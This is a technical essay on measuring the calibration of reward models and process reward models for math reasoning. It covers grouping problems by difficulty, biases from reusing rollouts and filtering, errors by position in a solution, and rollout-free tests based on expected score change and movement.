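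**Computing advantages in reinforcement learning.** Some algorithms sample several solutions to a problem and reinforce each according to its advantage, which is its score minus the group's average score. An error shared by every solution cancels out. If methods A and B are sampled equally often and have success rates of 0.7 and 0.3, scores of 0.9 and 0.5 give advantages of +0.2 and −0.2, the same as the true success rates would. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the right average and ranking, but their slope is wrong, which doubles the advantages to +0.4 and −0.4, so the slope matters here as well as the ranking.

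Many methods also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This removes errors in the slope, since both pairs of scores now give +1 and −1, but it can magnify score differences that have nothing to do with correctness. On a hard problem in the best-of-eight example, one solution in ten gets the high score of 0.82 and the rest get 0.18. The mean is 0.244 and the standard deviation is 0.192, so a high-scoring solution has an advantage of (0.82 − 0.244)/0.192 = 3. A correct solution to this problem would get the same advantage from a checker's verdicts, but 90% of the solutions that get it from the reward model's scores are wrong.

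## Grouping problems by difficulty

Few test sets have enough solutions per problem to measure calibration on each problem, so evaluators often sort problems into groups of similar difficulty, called strata, and compare the average score in each stratum with its success rate. They often find that a model is overconfident on hard problems and underconfident on easy ones. Whether this is a fault in the model depends on how the evaluator defined difficulty, because some definitions produce this pattern even for a perfectly calibrated model.

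### Definitions of difficulty

| Basis for the groups | Known before anyone checks the tested solutions? | What a gap between score and success rate can show |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | yes | the scores miss something people knew about the problems |
| Source dataset | yes | the scores don't carry over from one dataset to another |
| Another model's pass rate | yes, if someone has run that model and checked its answers | the scores miss something the other model's results reveal |
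| The tested model's pass rate | no | which problems have large errors, but not whether the scores are calibrated |
| The reward model's own average score | yes | problems that it rates as hard are easier or harder than it predicts |

MATH, the dataset from which MATH500 is drawn, has human difficulty labels from 1 to 5. Such labels don't always match how difficult problems are for a language model. *Omni-MATH* (2024) sorts olympiad problems into ten levels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved 86.5% of the problems at level 1, 25.3% at level 5, and 20.4% at level 9, so levels 5 to 9 are nearly a single difficulty group for this model.

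Other studies treat whole datasets as easy or hard. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a language model trained to state its confidence. The model was underconfident on MATH-500, but on the harder MinervaMath its average confidence was 23.0 percentage points above its accuracy. Datasets also differ in subject and answer format, so difficulty may not be the only cause of this change in calibration.

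Difficulty can also be estimated from the results of other models. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, a solver with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − θ)), and θ and b are both fitted to a table of results. The benchmark takes its results for three datasets from a public leaderboard of language models, and compares the difficulty ratings with people's rankings of pairs of problems. For competition problems, it uses human success rates instead, as *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) explains. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) also mixes definitions, using the human levels for MATH but sorting a set of physics questions into four groups by the pass rate of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct over 32 samples.

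An earlier paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, divided MATH problems into fifths by the solution-writing model's own pass rate. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) followed this approach in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using 2,048 samples per question. Their groups were better than MATH's human-assigned difficulty levels at predicting which problems benefit from extra computation. Because nobody can check the answers to new problems in advance, they also grouped problems by a reward model's average score over the same samples.

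A pass rate is a sensible basis for allocating computation, but using it to test calibration is riskier because the evaluator sorts problems by the same quantity that the scores are supposed to predict.

### Using the same rollouts to group and to test

Suppose every problem has a success probability of 0.5 and a perfect model gives every problem a score of 0.5. The evaluator runs eight rollouts per problem, and calls a problem easy if at least six succeed and hard if at most two do. Of the 256 equally likely sequences of results, 28 have six successes, eight have seven, and one has eight. The success rate among the "easy" problems is therefore

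(28 × 6 + 8 × 7 + 1 × 8) / (37 × 8) = 0.78.

| Successes out of 8 | Share of problems | Success rate, same rollouts | Success rate, new rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 14.5% | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 3 to 5 | 71.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 to 2 | 14.5% | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The perfect model seems underconfident by 0.28 on problems labeled easy and overconfident by 0.28 on those labeled hard, even though all the problems are equally difficult. Testing more problems would not fix this, because the evaluator sorted the problems by the random variation in their rollouts and then counted that same variation as the model's error.

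The error is smaller when problems actually differ in difficulty. If success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, problems with K successes in N rollouts have an average p of (K + 1)/(N + 2). Problems with eight successes in eight rollouts have an average p of 0.9, so a perfect model's scores for them also average 0.9, which looks 0.1 too low next to the observed rate of 1. The same error is 0.03 with 32 rollouts and 0.0005 with the 2,048 that Snell and colleagues used.

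The remedy is to use one set of rollouts for grouping and another for testing. With eight rollouts per problem, an evaluator can group by four and test on the other four, then swap the sets and average the results. Another method, which makes fuller use of the rollouts, groups each solution by the results of the other seven. If every problem has p = 0.5, those seven results provide no information about the eighth, so every group has an expected success rate of 0.5. Solutions to the same problem can fall into different groups, which is fine as long as the evaluator resamples whole problems to estimate the uncertainty.

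The same method works for prefixes. An evaluator could use the data from Park and colleagues to group a solution's prefixes by the results of the other seven solutions to the same problem, then compare the prefixes' scores with their rollout results.

Snell and colleagues divided the questions in each difficulty group into two halves, chose the best sampling strategy on one half and measured its accuracy on the other. This keeps a lucky choice of strategy from inflating the result, but it does not replace splitting the rollouts. If an evaluator forms the groups from eight rollouts and tests on the same eight, both halves contain the error shown in the table.

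### Calibrated scores that look overconfident on hard problems

New rollouts remove the noise from the groups, but a calibrated model can still look overconfident on hard problems. Suppose half the problems have a success probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1. A PRM scores the bare questions and can only partly tell the two kinds apart:

| | Share scored 0.7 | Share scored 0.3 | Average score | Success rate |
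|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 75% | 25% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Hard problems | 25% | 75% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Among the problems that score 0.7, 75% are easy, with a success rate of 0.9, and 25% are hard, with a success rate of 0.1, so the overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Among those that score 0.3, it is 0.3. The scores are therefore calibrated, but on average they are 0.3 too low on easy problems and 0.3 too high on hard ones. Unlimited rollouts would give the same result, because the difficulty groups depend on information that the score lacks.

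The size of this effect depends on how much of the variation in p the score captures. For a calibrated score S, E[p | S] = S, so the covariance between S and p equals the variance of S. The straight line that best predicts the score from the success probability therefore has the slope

Var(S)/Var(p) = 1 − grouping loss/Var(p).

In the example, Var(S) is 0.04 and Var(p) is 0.16, so the slope is 0.25. The success probability rises by 0.8 from hard problems to easy ones, but the average score rises by only 0.2. The slope reaches 1 only when the grouping loss is zero, meaning that the score determines every problem's success probability exactly.

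This effect can't explain every case of overconfidence on hard problems. If scores are calibrated on the pooled data, the gaps in the strata, weighted by size, add up to zero, so overconfidence on hard problems must be offset by underconfidence on easier ones. Park and colleagues found that a PRM was overconfident on MATH500 and even more so on the AIME, so missing information about difficulty cannot be the whole explanation there.

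### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) studies the same problem in other fields, where people judge forecasts only after extreme events such as financial crises. In its simulation, one forecaster knows the true average of the quantity being forecast, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to each of that forecaster's predictions. Over all cases, the mean squared error is 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist does better, with 1.61 against 2.12.

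Lerch and colleagues conclude that evaluators should avoid grouping cases by outcome but can safely group them by forecast. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the same advice for supermarket sales. Any product that sold nothing on a given day was over-forecast, because the expected number of sales is always above zero. For reward models, the equivalent is a problem with no successful rollouts, where every score above 0 looks too high.

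A success probability describes a problem rather than the outcome of one attempt, but evaluators learn it from outcomes, and grouping by it creates a similar incentive. In the example with scores of 0.7 and 0.3, a developer judged only on hard problems would do best with a model that scores everything 0.1. Lerch and colleagues found that the dilemma is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. Likewise, the apparent errors on easy and hard problems shrink as the reward model gets better at recognising difficulty.

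Separating correct solutions from incorrect ones groups them by outcome even more directly. Garg and colleagues grouped AIME problems by how often attempts at them succeeded, and compared their model's ratings of correct and incorrect solutions in each group. After training, the two sets of ratings were further apart and less variable, which they describe as better calibration. But this comparison measures discrimination. Average ratings of 0.9 for correct solutions and 0.5 for incorrect ones are as far apart as 0.7 and 0.3, and neither pair shows how often solutions with a given rating are correct. Their reliability diagram is better evidence of calibration.

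Filtering questions by outcome can also affect a comparison across difficulty levels. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) compares two ways of combining a PRM's step scores across the five MATH levels and finds no steady trend with difficulty. It includes only the 376 of 500 questions for which both methods selected a correct answer. The comparison between the methods is fair because both use the same questions. However, the level 5 questions that pass this filter are probably easier than level 5 questions in general, so a trend could exist in the full set.

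### Which groupings are fair tests

A grouping is a fair test of calibration if someone could have formed it without seeing the results under test. Human labels, source datasets, another model's pass rate and the reward model's own average score all qualify. An experimenter can also set the difficulty directly. The LifeEval questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) use a radius around the correct answer, and a smaller radius makes the task harder. Language models became more overconfident as the radius shrank. The radius did not depend on the models' answers, so this trend can't come from grouping questions by whether the models happened to get them right.

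A gap on a fair grouping, like an error on a single problem, may come from missing information. For example, the text of a MATH problem does not include its difficulty level. Someone who knows the level could still use the gap to improve the scores. If solutions to level 5 problems score 0.2 too high on average, subtracting 0.2 would improve the scores on new level 5 problems from the same source. This correction is impossible when problems are grouped by the tested model's pass rate, because nobody knows the pass rate of a new problem.

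Grouping problems by the reward model's average score can expose errors that pooled calibration hides. In the earlier best-of-eight example, the scores were 0.82 and 0.18, and pooled calibration was perfect. But the average score over many solutions is 0.756 for an easy problem, which has a success rate of 0.9, and 0.244 for a hard one, which has a success rate of 0.1. This average identifies the hard problems, although a single score doesn't. If the reward model gives a hard problem's solutions scores as high as an easy problem's, however, the problem is placed in the easy group, and that group's average may hide the model's errors on it.

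Existing results would be more useful if they included calibration at each human-assigned difficulty level. Park and colleagues report accuracy and the amount of sampling for each MATH500 level, and their fine-tuned PRM allowed about four times as many samples at level 5 as at level 1. Its predictions therefore change with difficulty in the right direction, but the amount of sampling alone doesn't show whether they are accurate at each level.

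### How base rates limit the error

In a stratum with success rate o, the average score can exceed o by at most 1 − o and fall below it by at most o. The maximum possible overconfidence is therefore larger in strata with lower success rates.

*PerfArena* (2026) tested 13 language models on programming problems from the website LeetCode, which labels them easy, medium or hard. There were 33 problems at each level, and each model wrote solutions in seven programming languages. Eleven of the models passed at least 90% of the time at every level. Suppose a reward model gives every solution a score of 1. For two of the language models, its average overestimate would be:

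| Model that writes the solutions | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

The reward model ignores its input and gives every solution the same score. It looks almost perfectly calibrated on GPT-6 Astra's solutions, but on GPT-5.4 mini's it looks more overconfident as the problems get harder. Testing it on problems that GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model, often fails would expose this weakness. In *PerfArena*, a problem's topic sometimes affected the pass rate more than its difficulty level did. GPT-5.4 mini passed 73% of hard problems but only 24% of number theory problems.

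As with whole test sets, a lower Brier score on easy problems may only mean that their outcomes are easier to predict. Evaluations should therefore report each stratum's success rate and the Brier score of a constant prediction equal to that rate.

### Problems with no or only successes

Some researchers drop problems that a model always or never solves. Garg and colleagues started from data that had already been filtered this way, using a moderate-sized model's results. Such filtering can be reasonable for training, because problems with identical results provide little contrast between good and bad solutions, but it can create errors in a calibration test.

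Suppose a perfect model gives a score of 0.9 to problems with p = 0.9, and each problem has eight solutions. All eight are correct for 43% of these problems. If the evaluator drops them, the success rate among the remaining solutions is

(0.9 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43) = 0.82,

so the perfect score looks 0.08 too high. By the same calculation, a score of 0.1 looks 0.08 too low. If the filter uses another model's results, it doesn't create this error, but the test then covers only problems of middling difficulty for that model.

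When a problem has no successes in its first eight rollouts, it is better to keep it in a separate stratum and test it with new rollouts. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an average of 10% of new rollouts on such problems will succeed. Even many failures on one problem can be weak evidence about a reward model, because they may all contain the same mistake. Garg and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B failed all 16 attempts at a problem, it tended to repeat the same wrong solution. Sixteen low scores on such a problem may show only that the reward model detects that one mistake.

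### The number and edges of the strata

Dividing problems into fifths by a language model's pass rate puts the same number in each group, but "hard" then means something different for each model. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solves 76.2% of MATH-500 problems more than 80% of the time. For this model, even the second-hardest fifth would consist mostly of problems that it usually solves.

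Liu and colleagues therefore use fixed cutoffs. Problems are easy if the pass rate is 50% to 100%, medium if it is 10% to 50%, and hard if it is below 10%. These groups mean the same thing for every language model, but their sizes can be very uneven. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, at least 381 of the 500 problems are easy.

Small groups give unreliable results. The highest level in *Omni-MATH* has only 16 problems, even after the benchmark merged its finer ratings into whole-number levels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved three of them, or 18.75%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 7% to 43%. An average reward-model score of 0.40 on these problems would look far too high but would still fall within the interval.

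Even with plenty of data, moving one edge can reverse a comparison. Suppose a test set has 1,000 solutions at each of five human levels, and two reward models score them as follows:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Score from model A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Score from model B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

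Model A treats level 3 as easy, while model B treats it as hard. Both are perfectly calibrated on the pooled data and have a Brier score of 0.18. The table below gives the average absolute gap between score and success rate, weighted by the size of each stratum.

| Strata | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1–3 and levels 4–5 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Levels 1–2 and levels 3–5 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Five separate levels | 0.08 | 0.08 |

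When the easier and harder problems are split after level 3, model A's average score matches the success rate in both groups. Model B averages 0.73 on the easier problems, where the success rate is 0.8, and 0.4 on the harder ones, where it is 0.3. When the split is after level 2, model B matches both rates and model A doesn't. Neither model is better, because each looks perfectly calibrated only when the evaluator splits the problems at the same level as the model does.

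Evaluators should set the boundaries between difficulty levels before they see the scores, and publish the signed gap and number of problems for each of the finest levels the data can support. Readers can then merge neighbouring levels and check whether the ranking changes.

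## Calibration by position in the reasoning

A PRM scores a solution many times, and its errors can change between the first step and the last. Suppose it gives a score of 0.7 to 1,000 prefixes that end early in a solution and 1,000 that end late. If 50% of the early prefixes and 90% of the late ones lead to a correct answer, the pooled success rate is 0.7 and the pooled calibration error is 0, even though the scores are 0.2 too high for the early prefixes and 0.2 too low for the late ones.

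The success probabilities also change along a solution. Before the first step, every attempt at a problem has the same p, so early values mostly reflect how hard the problem is. Near the end, most attempts have either found the key result or made an error that the model won't correct, so p is close to 1 or 0. The table shows a problem that a language model solves in half of its attempts. The first step raises p to 0.8 in half of the attempts and lowers it to 0.2 in the rest, and the second step moves it to 1 or 0.

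| | Start | After step 1 | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability p | 0.5 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 1 or 0 |
| Average of p over all attempts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brier score of an exact score, against one outcome | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Mean squared distance from p of a constant score of 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The exact score matches p at all three points, yet its Brier score falls to 0 because the outcomes become easier to predict. The constant score gets further and further from p, but its calibration error stays at 0 because half of the attempts succeed. At each position, an evaluator therefore needs both the signed gap in each score range and the squared error after subtracting rollout noise.

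### Steps, tokens and fractions

| Position measured by | Known while the model is writing | Short solutions still present at late positions | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step number | yes | no | the rule for dividing text into steps |
| Number of tokens | yes | no | the tokenizer and how wordy the model is |
| Fraction of the solution | no | yes | the final length |

Step numbers are hard to compare between studies because each study divides solutions differently. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025) splits solutions to MATH problems at line breaks and punctuation, then divides any piece longer than 100 characters where possible. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter et al., 2026) splits at blank lines and merges the pieces until each has at least 400 tokens. A 1,024-token solution, the longest that *VinePPO* allows,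 would have at most two steps under the second rule.

Only long solutions reach high step numbers and token counts, and these often come from harder problems. Suppose half of the solutions are to easy problems, take five steps and succeed 90% of the time, and the other half are to hard problems, take 15 steps and succeed 10% of the time. A PRM that scores everything 0.5 is calibrated after step 3, when both groups are included. After step 10, only the hard problems remain, and the score is 0.4 too high. On a plot of error against step number, the PRM would appear to get worse as the reasoning goes on, although its scores for the hard problems were already 0.4 too high after step 3.

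To check for this, an evaluator can recompute the gap at step 3 using only the solutions that reach step 10. Here the gap is again 0.4, so position isn't the cause. The check should use new rollouts from each prefix. A solution may run past step 10 because something went wrong, so using the original outcomes would bias the check.

The size of the effect follows from a simple average. If a share e of the solutions has ended before some position, with success rate r₁, and the rest have an average success probability of r₂, the overall rate is o = e r₁ + (1 − e) r₂. Therefore

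o − r₂ = e(r₁ − r₂),

which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in the example. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, raise the same issue for reinforcement learning methods that estimate success once, from the bare problem, and use that estimate at every later token. They state that p at a later token can be lower than this estimate by at most the probability that the attempt would already have ended. The formula confirms this bound for the average over unfinished solutions, since r₁ − r₂ is at most 1. For a single prefix, which is how they write it, the bound can fail. A wrong first step can lower p from 0.5 to 0 before any attempt has ended.

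Measuring position as a fraction of solution length lets every solution contribute data at every position. But the final length is unknown until the model finishes writing, so a system can't use a result such as "scores are 0.1 too high 80% of the way through" to correct scores during generation.

Measuring position as a fraction of a solution's length can also distort the test. Suppose p is still 0.5 after the first step. If the second step is right, the solution ends there and is correct. If it is wrong, the model writes two more steps and fails. Correct solutions therefore reach their halfway point after step 1, where an exact score is 0.5. Wrong ones reach it after step 2, where an exact score is 0. Every solution that scores 0.5 at its halfway point is correct, so the exact score looks 0.5 too low. New rollouts from the same prefixes would succeed half the time and show no error.

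### Errors of value networks along a solution

Kazemnejad and colleagues measured errors by position while studying proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO trains a value network to predict from each prefix how likely the solution is to succeed. The network is similar to a PRM trained on success, except that it must adapt to a policy that changes during training. VinePPO replaces the network's prediction with the success rate of a few rollouts, nine by default.

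To compare the value network with the nine-rollout estimates, the researchers ran 256 rollouts from each step of solutions by DeepSeekMath 7B, a math model, and treated the success rate as the ground truth. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that rate. The value network's accuracy started low and rose to 65% over training, while the rollout estimates were correct 70% to 90% of the time. The value network's average error grew as the reasoning progressed, while the error of the rollout estimates shrank.

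The tolerance of 0.05 is tight for a ground truth estimated from 256 rollouts. At p = 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of 0.031, so about 12% of the time it misses the true value by more than 0.05 and a perfect prediction would be marked wrong. At p = 0.9, this happens less than 1% of the time. Since p tends towards 0 or 1 late in a solution, even a perfect predictor would appear to become more accurate later in the solution.

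The tolerance affects the nine-rollout estimates even more. They can only be multiples of 1/9, which are 0.111 apart, so at most one value of K counts as correct for any prefix. If the ground truth is 0.5, no value counts as correct, because 4/9 and 5/9 both miss it by 0.056. An accuracy of 70% to 90% is possible only because many prefixes had success probabilities near 0 or 1.

The rollout estimates improve near the end for a similar reason. Their variance is p(1 − p)/N, so with nine rollouts the standard error is 0.167 at p = 0.5, 0.100 at p = 0.9 and 0.033 at p = 0.99. Kazemnejad and colleagues likewise attribute the trend to outcomes being less random after later steps, and any estimate based on rollouts would show the same trend.

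The value network's trend is more informative, but it has at least two explanations. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the network can rely on memory, while later steps vary more. A network that recognised the problem and ignored the solution would also produce this trend. In the opening example, a constant score of 0.5 has an average error of 0 at the start, 0.3 after the first step and 0.5 at the end. Plotting the network's error alongside that of a constant score, set to each problem's starting success rate, would show how much the steps improve the network's predictions.

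### Later studies and what they take as truth

Three studies from 2026 also report results by position, but they measure different things. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) redesigned the value network to add up per-token changes. Subhnil and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) had GPT-5-mini judge whether individual steps were sound.

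| Study | Taken as truth | Result by position |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | success rate of new continuations | error grows towards the end, but stays below that of a standard value network |
| Subhnil and colleagues | final answer for the main probe, 4 to 16 rollouts per prefix for locating failures | the step that makes a solution unrecoverable usually comes late |
| Murugaboopathy and colleagues | human labels of step soundness | the judge is too strict, and more so on later steps |

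Checking whether a score matches the success probability at a given position requires rollouts. The human labels in *LUCID* come from PRM800K, a public collection of judgements on steps in math solutions. GPT-5-mini, the judge, rated 83.1% of the steps as sound, while the human labellers rated 91.3% as sound. The correlation between a step's position and the judge's error was −0.25, so position accounts for about 6% of the variation in the errors. Telling the judge how strict it was overall improved its ratings as much as telling it both that and the trend with position.

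Wang and colleagues also tested whether value networks predict the direction p moves. They ran up to 128 continuations from each of nine points between 10% and 90% of the way through each solution to a set of training problems, then compared the change in success rate between neighbouring points with the change in the network's prediction. A standard network predicted the direction correctly 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. In a separate comparison with a fixed policy and the same loss, the redesigned network was correct 52.7% of the time and the standard one 50.7%.

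All of these results are close to guessing, but even a perfect network wouldn't reach 100%. If p rises from 0.50 to 0.53, the difference between two success rates, each estimated from 128 continuations, has a standard error of 0.0625, so the measured change has the right sign only about 69% of the time, excluding ties. The researchers left out pairs of points with identical success rates, which were 27.5% to 52.5% of all pairs, depending on the method and stage of training. Long stretches of many solutions therefore seem to have little effect on the chance of success.

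Subhnil and colleagues looked for the step after which a failing solution had almost no chance of recovery. The median position of this step was 70% of the way through the solution for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one. For the smaller model, a rule that used only the solution's length came within two steps of it 46.9% of the time. A probe trained for this task did so 46.3% of the time and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Showing that scores respond to errors requires this kind of comparison, because a score that drops late in every solution would seem to detect them.

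To control for position directly, the researchers compared the main probe's score at the failing step with its scores at other steps in the same part of the same solution. The score was still lower at the failing step for the larger model, but they found no difference for the smaller model, which had about a tenth as many solutions.

The main probe had a low overall ECE, 0.014 for the smaller model and 0.024 for the larger. But on the larger model's wrong solutions, it often failed to detect that a step had ruined the solution. It gave a final score of at least 0.5 to 81% of the wrong solutions ruined by a single step, compared with 47% of those that remained recoverable throughout. The overall ECE can be low despite these high scores because it also covers correct solutions, which both groups exclude.

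The rollouts in this study may have had a bias that depends on position. The original solutions could run to about 16,000 tokens, but each rollout could add at most 4,096 tokens. The measured success rate could therefore rise along a solution simply because later rollouts had less left to write. An evaluator can avoid this by letting each rollout use all the tokens left in the original limit after the prefix.

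### A test that needs no rollouts

For solutions that a model samples freely, an evaluator can test scores along the way without running any rollouts. The success probability of a prefix is the average of the success probabilities after each possible next step, weighted by how likely the model is to write that step:

p(h) = Σ Pr(next step is a | h) × p(h, a).

If pₜ is the success probability after step t, then E[pₜ₊₁ | h] = pₜ. A single step can raise or lower this probability, but the expected change is zero.

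In the opening example, p moves from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, so its average is still 0.5. Wang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show that each step multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of the step's frequency in successful continuations to its frequency in failing ones. If a step appears in 80% of successful continuations and 20% of failing ones, the odds rise from 1 to 4 and p rises to 0.8.

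Scores that equal the success probability must also have no expected change:

E[Sₜ₊₁ − Sₜ | h] = 0.

No evaluator has enough data to check this for each prefix. But evaluators can group the changes by anything known at step t, such as the current score, the step number or the topic of the problem, and the average change in each group should be close to zero. When a solution ends, the checker's verdict of 1 or 0 replaces the score, and the solution stays in the data with that value. Dropping finished solutions would again leave only long solutions at late steps. Positions must be step numbers or token counts, not fractions of the length.

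The raw PRM that Park and colleagues tested would fail this test badly. Its scores for MATH500 questions without any solution steps were about 0.76 too high for Llama-3.2-1B, so they have to fall by that much on average before the verdict. The average change at each step would show where in the solution this correction happens. A design like theirs, with eight original solutions to each of 500 problems, provides enough data for the test. If the total change has a variance of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.3 within problems, its average has a standard error of about 0.014.

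### Movement and uncertainty

The second test concerns how much the scores move. Let d be the change from Sₜ to Sₜ₊₁. Expanding the squares gives

Sₜ(1 − Sₜ) − Sₜ₊₁(1 − Sₜ₊₁) = d² − (1 − 2Sₜ)d.

If the scores have no expected change, the last term averages zero, which leaves

E[d²] = E[Sₜ(1 − Sₜ)] − E[Sₜ₊₁(1 − Sₜ₊₁)].

The uncertainty in a score of s is measured by s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and 0 at scores of 0 and 1. The expected squared movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin proposed this equality in 2021 as a test of how people revise their beliefs. Over a whole solution, the squared movements should add up on average to the uncertainty in the first score.

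In the opening example, the score first moves up or down by 0.3, a squared change of 0.09. From 0.8, it then rises by 0.2 with probability 0.8 or falls by 0.8 with probability 0.2, so the expected squared change is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. This is the same from 0.2, so the total is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.5 × 0.5.

If the total is too high, (1 − 2Sₜ)d is positive on average, so scores above 0.5 tend to fall and scores below 0.5 tend to rise. This would happen if the PRM overreacted to single steps and later reversed the change. If the total is too low, the scores respond too slowly.

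The test can catch errors that checking calibration at each step would miss. Suppose a PRM scores solutions 0.8 or 0.2 after the first step, both calibrated, and then scores every solution 0.5 after a second step that doesn't change the chance of success. Half of the solutions succeed, so the 0.5 scores are calibrated too. But the movements add up to 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.43 instead of 0.25, because the second score leaves out the information in the first.

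The test is also sensitive to noise in the scores. If each score equals p plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise adds only 0.01 to the Brier score, but it adds 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 to the excess movement at every step, or 0.20 over ten steps. Rollout rates are also noisy, so K/N would fail the movement test even though it is right on average.

### What the tests can't establish

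A PRM can pass both tests and still be useless. If it gives every prefix the base rate o until the verdict arrives, the average change is zero, and the score moves only once, with an expected squared change of o(1 − o), which equals the starting uncertainty. Checking the average change separately for easy and hard problems would reveal the problem. If the tests leave out the final verdict, even a PRM that always gives 0.9 to solutions that nearly always fail would pass, because its score never changes.

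The movement test can't replace the test for average change. At a score of 0.5, the factor 1 − 2Sₜ is zero, so any move from there satisfies the equality. If every score rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the squared movement is 0.16 and the uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.09, so the test would miss an upward trend of 0.4. Excess movement early in a solution can also cancel a shortage later in the total, so the results should be reported for each step as well as in total.

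A PRM can fail this test, or have a high calibration error, and still judge steps correctly. If its score is the probability that every step so far is valid, new steps can only lower that probability, so the score will drift downwards even when it is exactly right.

Both tests also require that nobody selects solutions based on whether they end up correct. In the opening example, exact scores for the solutions that end up correct average 0.5 at the start, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 after the first step, and 1 at the end. For the wrong ones, the averages are 0.5, 0.32 and 0. Exact scores therefore rise on average along correct solutions and fall along wrong ones, but many badly calibrated scores do too.

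Search breaks the tests in a similar way because it selects steps by their scores. Suppose a search starts from a prefix with p = 0.5, samples two next steps, each equally likely to have p = 0.8 or p = 0.2, and keeps the one with the higher score. With an exact PRM, it keeps a step with p = 0.8 three times out of four, so the average score rises to 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The PRM would fail the tests because its scores drift upward by 0.15. The drift would disappear only if the scores predicted success under the rest of the search instead of under ordinary sampling.
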